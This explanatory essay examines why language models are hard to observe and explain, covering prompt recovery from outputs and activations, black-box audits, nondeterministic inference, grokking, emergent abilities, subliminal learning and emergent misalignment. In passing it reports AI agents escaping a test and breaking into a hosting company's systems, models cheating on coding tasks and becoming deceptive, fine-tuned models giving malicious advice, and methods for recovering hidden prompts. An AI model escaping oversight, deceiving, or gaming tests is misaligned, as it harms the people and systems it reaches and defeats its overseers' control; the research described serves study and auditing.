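Liu and colleagues tried this on two models with public weights, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. The simplest test used 100 hidden prompts of one token each, with sentences from film reviews as the user's messages, and let the model write up to 100 tokens. In another test, the hidden prompt was the average of the number lists for ten random tokens. They also gave the models a simple non-text memory, told the observer its starting state, and hid only a setting that controlled how much it stored. The table gives the approximate size of the largest indistinguishable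 set as a share of all the possibilities.

| What the observer could not see | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-word system prompt | 35% | 20% |
| System prompt that is not a word | 70% | 15% |
| Setting of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

About 35 of the 100 one-word prompts led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text. This figure describes the worst case, and an observer who saw a rarer output could narrow the prompt down further.

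A well-chosen question helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues searched for the user message that would best separate 1,000 one-word prompts in GPT-2. With that message, the largest set of prompts that could not be told apart shrank to ten, or about 1 per cent. The message still did not identify every prompt, and nobody could have typed it into a chat window, because it was a list of numbers that corresponds to no word.

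GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2-7B from 2023, and both are tiny by current standards. One-word prompts are also unlike real ones, which may run to several pages and are meant to change the answers. A long prompt should leave more traces in the output, but there are vastly more possible long prompts, and many differ only in wording and would produce the same replies.

The experiments also used greedy selection, in which the program always takes the highest-scoring token. This probably makes prompts look better hidden than they are in most chatbots. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 under one hidden prompt and 0.9 under another. With greedy selection, the model writes "Paris" every time under both prompts. If the program instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, a user who opens 100 new conversations will see "Paris" about 60 times under the first prompt and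 about 90 times under the second, and can tell the prompts apart. Nobody seems to have published the same test with random draws or with a larger, more recent model.

A regulator investigating an accident can typically see no more of a model than a user can. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the investigator has only inputs and outputs, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more.

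### What outsiders have recovered

In practice, people have recovered a good deal from commercial and open models, though some of it concerns the rules rather than the state. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported using ordinary queries to work out the width of some of OpenAI's commercial models, which is how many numbers the model keeps for each token. The width is a small part of what must already be known to apply Kalman's test, and most of the weights remain unknown.

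Other researchers have tried to recover hidden prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that methods that use the model's replies recover the prompt only approximately. Methods that use next-token probabilities do better, but they aren't guaranteed to recover the prompt either. A provider that stops showing customers these probabilities therefore makes its prompts harder to recover.

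Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the input exactly from the activations. They proved that in a language model of the usual design, two different prompts will produce different activations at the last token with probability one, provided the weights start from random values and ordinary training adjusts them. This holds even though many steps inside the model discard information when taken separately. An engineer could still force two prompts to produce the same activations, for instance by giving two words identical starting lists of numbers. The proof also assumes components that vary smoothly, which seems to exclude the step by which gpt-oss switches between experts.

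They checked the claim on 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code. None of the about 5 billion pairs of texts had the same activations in any model they tested. In a more demanding test, they took the ten prompts with the most similar activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched.

The program recovers the prompt one token at a time. Suppose a language has only the words a, b and c, and the true prompt is "a b". The program runs the model on each word and checks which one reproduces the activations recorded at the first position. That word is a, so it then compares the activations from "a a", "a b" and "a c" with those recorded at the second position. A real vocabulary is far larger, so the program uses calculus to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts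 of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

This method needs the weights and the activations at every position in one layer, so a chatbot's users could not apply it to a hosted model. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing activations in effect stores its users' exact words, even if it has deleted the text.

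The claim that language models are *injective*, meaning that they never turn two inputs into the same result, needs a qualification. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the models are not invertible in the strict sense, because someone who can feed in arbitrary numbers can find an input that looks nothing like the original but gives nearly the same output. They are invertible only for the kind of input they actually receive. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise consider only sequences of tokens.

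Their result helps locate where an outside observer loses information. The activations preserve the whole input, but the model then uses them to choose one token. gpt-oss chooses from 201,088 tokens, so each visible token conveys at most about 18 bits. The list of 2,880 numbers behind that token takes up about 46,000 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits.

### Are outputs enough for an audit?

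An auditor checking whether a model is safe or fair may not need to know its complete state. Companies have an interest in keeping the weights private, so it is important to know how much an auditor can learn through black-box access, which means asking the model questions and reading its answers.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outputs alone reveal too little about a model for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so tests can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out, and they can easily miss a model that misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears. An auditor who sees only the final answer also cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing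 the underlying fault.

To show what more access would add, Casper and colleagues discuss an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can only suggest that it doesn't. The auditor would have stronger evidence, in their view, if a classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones.

The exact recovery result, published a year later, weakens this example. If a user has mentioned voting conservative, the activations contain that sentence along with the rest of the prompt, so some classifier could find it. A failed search shows only that the information was not in a form the auditor's classifier could use. That may still be worth knowing, since the model might have trouble using the information too.

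*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives a more formal argument against relying on text. For example, a user might ask a model what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. An honest model would report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model that relies on the question alone will respond the same way in both cases, so it must fail in one of them. A supervisor who has no time to look for the study will also see the same plausible reply whether or not it is true.

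This proof keeps the model the same while changing the world around it, but a published study may have been in the training data and so have affected the weights and the reply. The proof shows that text cannot guarantee honesty, but text can still offer clues. In Mason and Anand's experiments, made-up answers tended to be longer. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, length alone scored 0.63, and combinations of clues from the text never did better than 0.70. A measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens reached 0.757, which still leaves many mistakes. For invented citations, this measure pointed the wrong way because the models' probabilities were more concentrated than for real ones.

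Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access lets auditors test the model that people will use, whereas models that share training data or a training procedure can behave quite differently. Black-box tests also remain valid when the developer changes the model's design, and they reveal fewer trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that outputs reveal nothing about a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. They recommend deciding which claim to test and how much error to tolerate before deciding how much access to request. They think full access is often unnecessary.

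The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since neither thinks questions and answers are always enough. But Cen and Alur wrote that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the auditor's questions reach the same system as everyone else's and the developer passes on the real answers.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access matters by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what they could see. In one task, the networks had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Asking the classifier more questions helped, but access to its internals hardly did. The difference in treatment is a difference between the classifier's average outputs for the two groups, so it can be estimated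 from outputs alone.

By contrast, when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input, auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (0.50 on the same kind of scale), however many questions they asked. Their performance rose by 0.08 on average when they could also see the numerical score behind each answer, and rose further when they had access to the internal layers.

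Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the auditors could recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 sample conversations and no activations, 0.92 with 100 conversations and the activations of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and the activations of one layer. Adding activations from more layers barely raised the score.

All the lies in the training examples came from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the auditors' average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and in one case was close to chance. The auditors may have learned to detect the instruction rather than the lie. The activations contained more information than the text, but the auditors still had to know what to look for.

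Outsiders can rarely choose how much they see. Goyal and colleagues describe an inquiry held after OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

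### Knowing the state without an explanation

None of these restrictions applies to someone who runs gpt-oss-120b on their own computer, writes the system prompt and sets the program to always choose the highest-scoring token. If they ask for the capital of France, the indistinguishable set has one member, and they can usually predict the reply by rerunning the computation.

People who have worked out the model's inner state may still be unable to say why it answers with a full sentence instead of one word. For the train, finding the position and velocity was nearly the whole task, because the rules that connect them fit on two lines and are easy to understand. The rules of gpt-oss are its billions of weights. Kalman's test takes the rules as given, so a system can pass it even if nobody understands what they do.

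## Which strange behaviours were explained by finding a hidden variable?

A language model on a company's servers often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make its answers identical. Engineers have traced the difference to a variable that customers can't see. Researchers have looked for hidden variables behind several other odd behaviours, with more mixed results.

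### Different answers to the same prompt

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, describes a test of this problem. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They set the temperature to zero, so the program made no random draws, but they got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

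The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result slightly. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher.

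Many engineers blamed the chips, whose cores all work at once and may finish in a different order on each run. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, and got exactly the same result each time. The operations a language model needs to write text normally add numbers in a fixed order.

But that order can change with the number of requests the server processes together. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines their subtotals. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so traffic can change the rounding even though one user's words don't become part of another's answer.

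The customer therefore can't see the batch size, though the company running the server could record it. To test the explanation, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that were sensitive to batch size so that they always added numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made the software slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on the fix.

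A different chip or software version can still change the answer. Batch size also doesn't explain why "Queens" and "New York City" had such similar scores. Someone would have to study the model itself to find out.

### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly start getting the new ones right. Researchers call this *grokking*.

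In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer network that learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent.

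Nanda and colleagues found that the network added numbers by turning them into angles. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Moving 55 marks from the top and then 71 more takes the pointer once around and on to mark 13. The network represented each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combined the two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

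cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It used a similar formula for the sine, then scored every possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, for example, the answer 21 is 8 too high. At frequency 14, an error of 8 moves the pointer 112 marks, almost a full turn, so 21 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, it moves the pointer 280 marks, nearly two and a half turns, so 21 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 21 totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

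Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made the answers much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss, a measure of error, by 70 per cent, so the other frequencies had been adding noise.

They then went back to copies of the network saved during training. For each copy they measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. These measurements divided training into three phases:

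- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised its examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
- Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it came to rely more and more on the five frequencies, but its loss on new pairs barely moved.
- Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped.

The new method had therefore formed well before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, explains that the memorised solution had been interfering with the new method's results. Nanda and colleagues think the memorised solution was removed by weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never grokked. With enough training examples, there was no delay between learning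 the examples and getting new pairs right.

People who watched only the scores could not see the circuit growing. Even with every weight available, it was hard to see without first knowing which frequencies to look for, and Nanda and colleagues learned those from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would happen, and their measures work only for small networks on this task.

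Later work explained more of the timing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 study by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. Their theory correctly predicted two new effects: a network that had grokked could go back to memorising if training continued on too few examples, and some networks would improve late but only partly. The mechanism can also vary. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that other researchers found two algorithms for modular addition in such networks, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", and that how training produces them is still much less well understood than the algorithms themselves.

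### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Larger language models sometimes pass tests that smaller ones fail completely. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that such abilities could not be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models' results. This worried people concerned with safety, since a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

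Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
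|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises gradually down the table, but the last column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. The first model would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly between the small and large models. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict scoring.

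Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability. Those are natural ways to mark a test, so the count is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence came from rescoring Google's LaMDA models using the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, which made the jumps disappear.

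The hidden variable here was the model's chance of getting each token right. The published graphs did not show it, although researchers with access to the models could often have measured it.

The strict scores are still useful. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails, and someone who needs ten correct steps should want to know when a model can manage all ten. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to treating a jump in the score as an unpredictable change in the model, but, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes, they did not tell researchers to stop using such scores.

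Some jumps in performance still appear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Accuracy and two continuous scores based on the model's probabilities all began to improve only once the model's overall loss in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

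*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) took small models that had learned addition from different random starts and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. Even on a continuous score, the results fell into separate clusters. If larger models are more likely to land in the high-scoring cluster, the average over many models may rise smoothly even though each model either learns the skill or doesn't.

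*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a mathematical counterexample to the scoring explanation. It describes a lookup task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. Scoring doesn't easily explain grokking either, because loss is a continuous measure and in Nanda's experiment the loss on new pairs dropped suddenly. However, that drop happened during the training of one network, while Wei and colleagues compared networks of different sizes.

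Another explanation for some of the jumps is that larger models are better at *in-context learning*, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reviews the argument that several supposedly new abilities are in-context learning in different settings. Researchers can test this by removing the examples from the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this test, along with using continuous scores, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

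*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the published examples, but this doesn't mean the next jump will also be an illusion.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference to another through apparently unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and largely repeat their method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model, told in its system prompt that it loves cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything else. In Cloud's experiments, this removed 23 to 38 per cent of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A "student" model is then fine-tuned, or trained further,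 on the remaining numbers without ever seeing the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to get this effect when the teacher and student were different models. They proposed that the two must start from the same weights. They proved that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

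An imaginary model with two weights, u and v, illustrates the effect. Its answers about numbers depend on u + v, and its liking for cats depends on v alone. Two copies, a teacher and a student, start with both weights at 0. Raising the teacher's v to 1 gives it a liking for cats and also shifts its number answers from 0 to 1. The student then trains to match those answers. Training raises both of its weights equally, because they affect the error equally, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for cats, though its training examples contained only numbers. In a real network, what a weight does depends partly on the random values that training started from. A student that started from different values may therefore be able to match the numbers by changing weights that don't affect its liking for cats.

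Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, which include models that differ only in their starting weights or only in their original training data. They counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than every student in a control group trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives this count and the median increase in that probability among the students counted, in percentage points.

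| Difference between teacher and student | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: increase | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Training data (its order in Pythia, the texts in OLMo) | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student are the same model, but it does not require them to share starting weights. Sharing starting weights made a clear difference among the Pythia models but almost none among the OLMo models with different training texts. This counts against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argued that the link between a preference and particular numbers is close to random and that only models with the same starting weights would share it.

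Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. In Pythia, then, anyone who knew what to compare the counts with could have found much of the signal by counting how often each number appeared.

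Nief and colleagues think the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen model learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place. Before the training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its replies. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent when the test used the same system prompt and in 12.9 per cent when the test used none. When Nief and colleagues switched off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared for the preferences they tested, which were for cats and eagles.

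Tang and colleagues, however, did see the effect after training all the weights of a Pythia model. That model is far smaller than the Qwen model, so both results may be correct. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* lists several rival explanations still under discussion, including one in which raising one token's probability unavoidably raises that of an unrelated token. Students can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for the original trait alone may miss the change.

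Someone reading the training data can't tell which model produced it or what system prompt that model had. A developer who kept records of both would at least know when to be careful, but couldn't tell from them which trait had passed to the student, or how strongly.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports their figures as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. Most of the broader effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same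 flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced the same effect as training on code. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

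They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into candidate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on test questions had increased most. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. They named the one with the greatest effect the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

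On this account, the model had learned to represent malicious characters before the fine-tuning began, and training on bad answers made it more likely to act like one. Several other results are consistent with this. Bad behaviour also spread when OpenAI trained a model using only a numerical reward for incorrect answers. Such a reward contains far less information than 6,000 written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training relied on something already in the model. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

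In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of answers malicious. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf intervened during training, whereas Wang and colleagues had examined models afterwards. He gave an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. When he removed this difference from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run, malicious answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random set of directions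 of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model's activations made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers malicious.

This is strong evidence that the persona matters in that model, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the broader change simply by preventing the training from working. Nadaf also did not reproduce Betley's contrast between the two presentations of the code. In his experiments, 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of answers were malicious after training on the security-course version, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after training on the ordinary insecure code.

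*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving how it plays each character. If the model still turned malicious, that would show that a shift towards harmful characters can happen without this damage.

The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI prompted GPT-4o itself to write most of their bad examples. With examples written by people, they saw broad misbehaviour only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

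### Which cases fit Ashby's account?

The varying answers about Feynman are the closest match to Ashby's machine. The batch size corresponds to Z, and an observer who could see it would find nothing erratic in the server's behaviour. Ashby's remedy for Observer Two is to look back over earlier inputs, but this would not help a customer, whose records don't include other people's requests.

A hidden variable only partly explains subliminal learning. The result is more like Ashby's conjuring trick, because the preference reaches the student by a route that a reader of the numbers would never think to check. Knowing which model wrote the numbers makes the result less mysterious, but it does not explain why the OLMo models passed on a preference about as well without a shared starting point as with one.

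Many abilities seemed to appear suddenly because researchers scored answers only as "right" or "wrong", which hid gradual improvement. Ashby's observer similarly lost the differences between states by calling them all P. Finer scores removed those jumps. For the jumps that remain, *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that the only real way to tell whether a model has gained a new ability is to look at how its internal representations have changed.

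Researchers needed a new concept to know what to measure in grokking and emergent misalignment. Nanda and colleagues could read every weight in their network, but they had no reason to single out five frequencies until they thought of addition as movement around a circle. OpenAI's researchers could likewise read all of GPT-4o's activations before they had the concept of a "toxic persona". They gave a feature that name after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and someone who studied other texts might decide it represents something else.

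## Why is a model still hard to explain when every number inside it can be read?

The developers of a language model can read all its weights and activations, yet can't explain much of what it does. This is the main objection to blaming hidden variables for the puzzling behaviour of AI.

In a language model, a neuron is a unit in one of the small networks that follow each attention block. It combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, its activation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the hope that a model could be reverse-engineered, since whoever has the computer can see the neurons, the connections between them and which ones are active. Researchers first looked for one neuron per concept, such as one active whenever the text was about cats, but soon gave up.

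Ashby called a system "very large" if a particular observer cannot observe all of it, control all of it or finish the calculations needed to predict it. He advised the observer to stop trying to know the whole system and to look instead for partial knowledge that is complete in itself and good enough for the purpose.

He had less to say about how to find the right simplification. Only one of his two groupings made the five-state machine look regular. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, so an observer could try them all, but ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and 20 states in about 52 trillion.

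The language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, according to a report in Hindustan Times. Processing a text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 307 million neuron activations. Reading one every second without a break would take nearly ten years, and GPT-2 XL is small by current standards.

### A fully recorded microprocessor

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a human brain, and some have hoped that recording them all would explain how it works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this idea on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which dates from the 1970s and powered the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny switches.

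The simulated chip ran the start of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor without error and remove any of them. They then analysed the chip with methods neuroscientists use on brains.

- They removed transistors one at a time, as a neurologist might study patients with brain injuries. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might have announced the discovery of a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".
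- They compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. Some transistors followed it closely, much as some neurons in the eye and brain do, although none of them has the job of representing brightness.
- They averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip and found rhythms like those in brain recordings.
- They searched the full recording for a few patterns that accounted for most of the activity. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

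Engineers, by contrast, describe the 6502 by what its parts do. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, a decoder translates it into control signals, small stores called registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds them. The analyses found the clock and the read-write signal but recovered little else of this organisation. A "*Donkey Kong* transistor" might be part of an adding circuit that the other games didn't need in the same way.

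The games were part of the problem, because almost any program uses the decoder, the registers and the arithmetic unit all the time. Watching a game therefore does little to distinguish them. An engineer who suspected that one area did addition would feed it chosen pairs of numbers and check the results. Jonas and Kording's methods mostly looked for patterns in the data and did not test an idea about how the chip worked. The two researchers suggested that neuroscientists test their methods on systems like this one, where the right answer is known.

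The 6502 has no hidden variables, yet a complete recording of it still left its organisation obscure. That result stands even though a chip is a poor model of a brain or a language model in some respects. Engineers designed the chip in separate parts, and losing a single transistor often stops it completely, while trained networks usually tolerate the loss of a neuron. Researchers also have better methods for studying networks than the experiment used, and Nanda's group recovered an algorithm.

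### Why a formula may not explain a decision

People affected by an automated decision ask a narrower question than engineers do. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such people are entitled to know in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested she could not afford it. She asked how the credit agency had reached that result.

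The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. The bank in the earlier example could meet that standard by telling its applicant that an income of €45,000 would have secured the loan.

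The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that the agency must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would then weigh the two sides' interests. The authority may therefore receive the formula while the customer receives an explanation.

The judgment is harder to apply to a large neural network. Its operator can rerun it with changes to a person's data to see which ones alter the result. But no one can describe the principles it applied without first knowing what they were.

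### Neurons that respond to several things

Those principles are hard to find partly because many neurons seem to have no single meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to recognise the contents of photographs. After thousands of hours studying its neurons, they thought most were understandable. For example, some neurons responded to curves in photographs and drawings, and stopped responding as the curve turned away from the angle they detected. The group could build a fair imitation of these neurons by setting the weights by hand.

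Neuron 4e:55, by contrast, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared a subtle feature and decided that they did not. When they had a program generate images to excite the neuron as much as possible, the images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things *polysemantic*.

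Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace how a network works. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and a chain of three such neurons has 125.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the concepts are spaced evenly around a circle, each corresponds to a different pair of activations:

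| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

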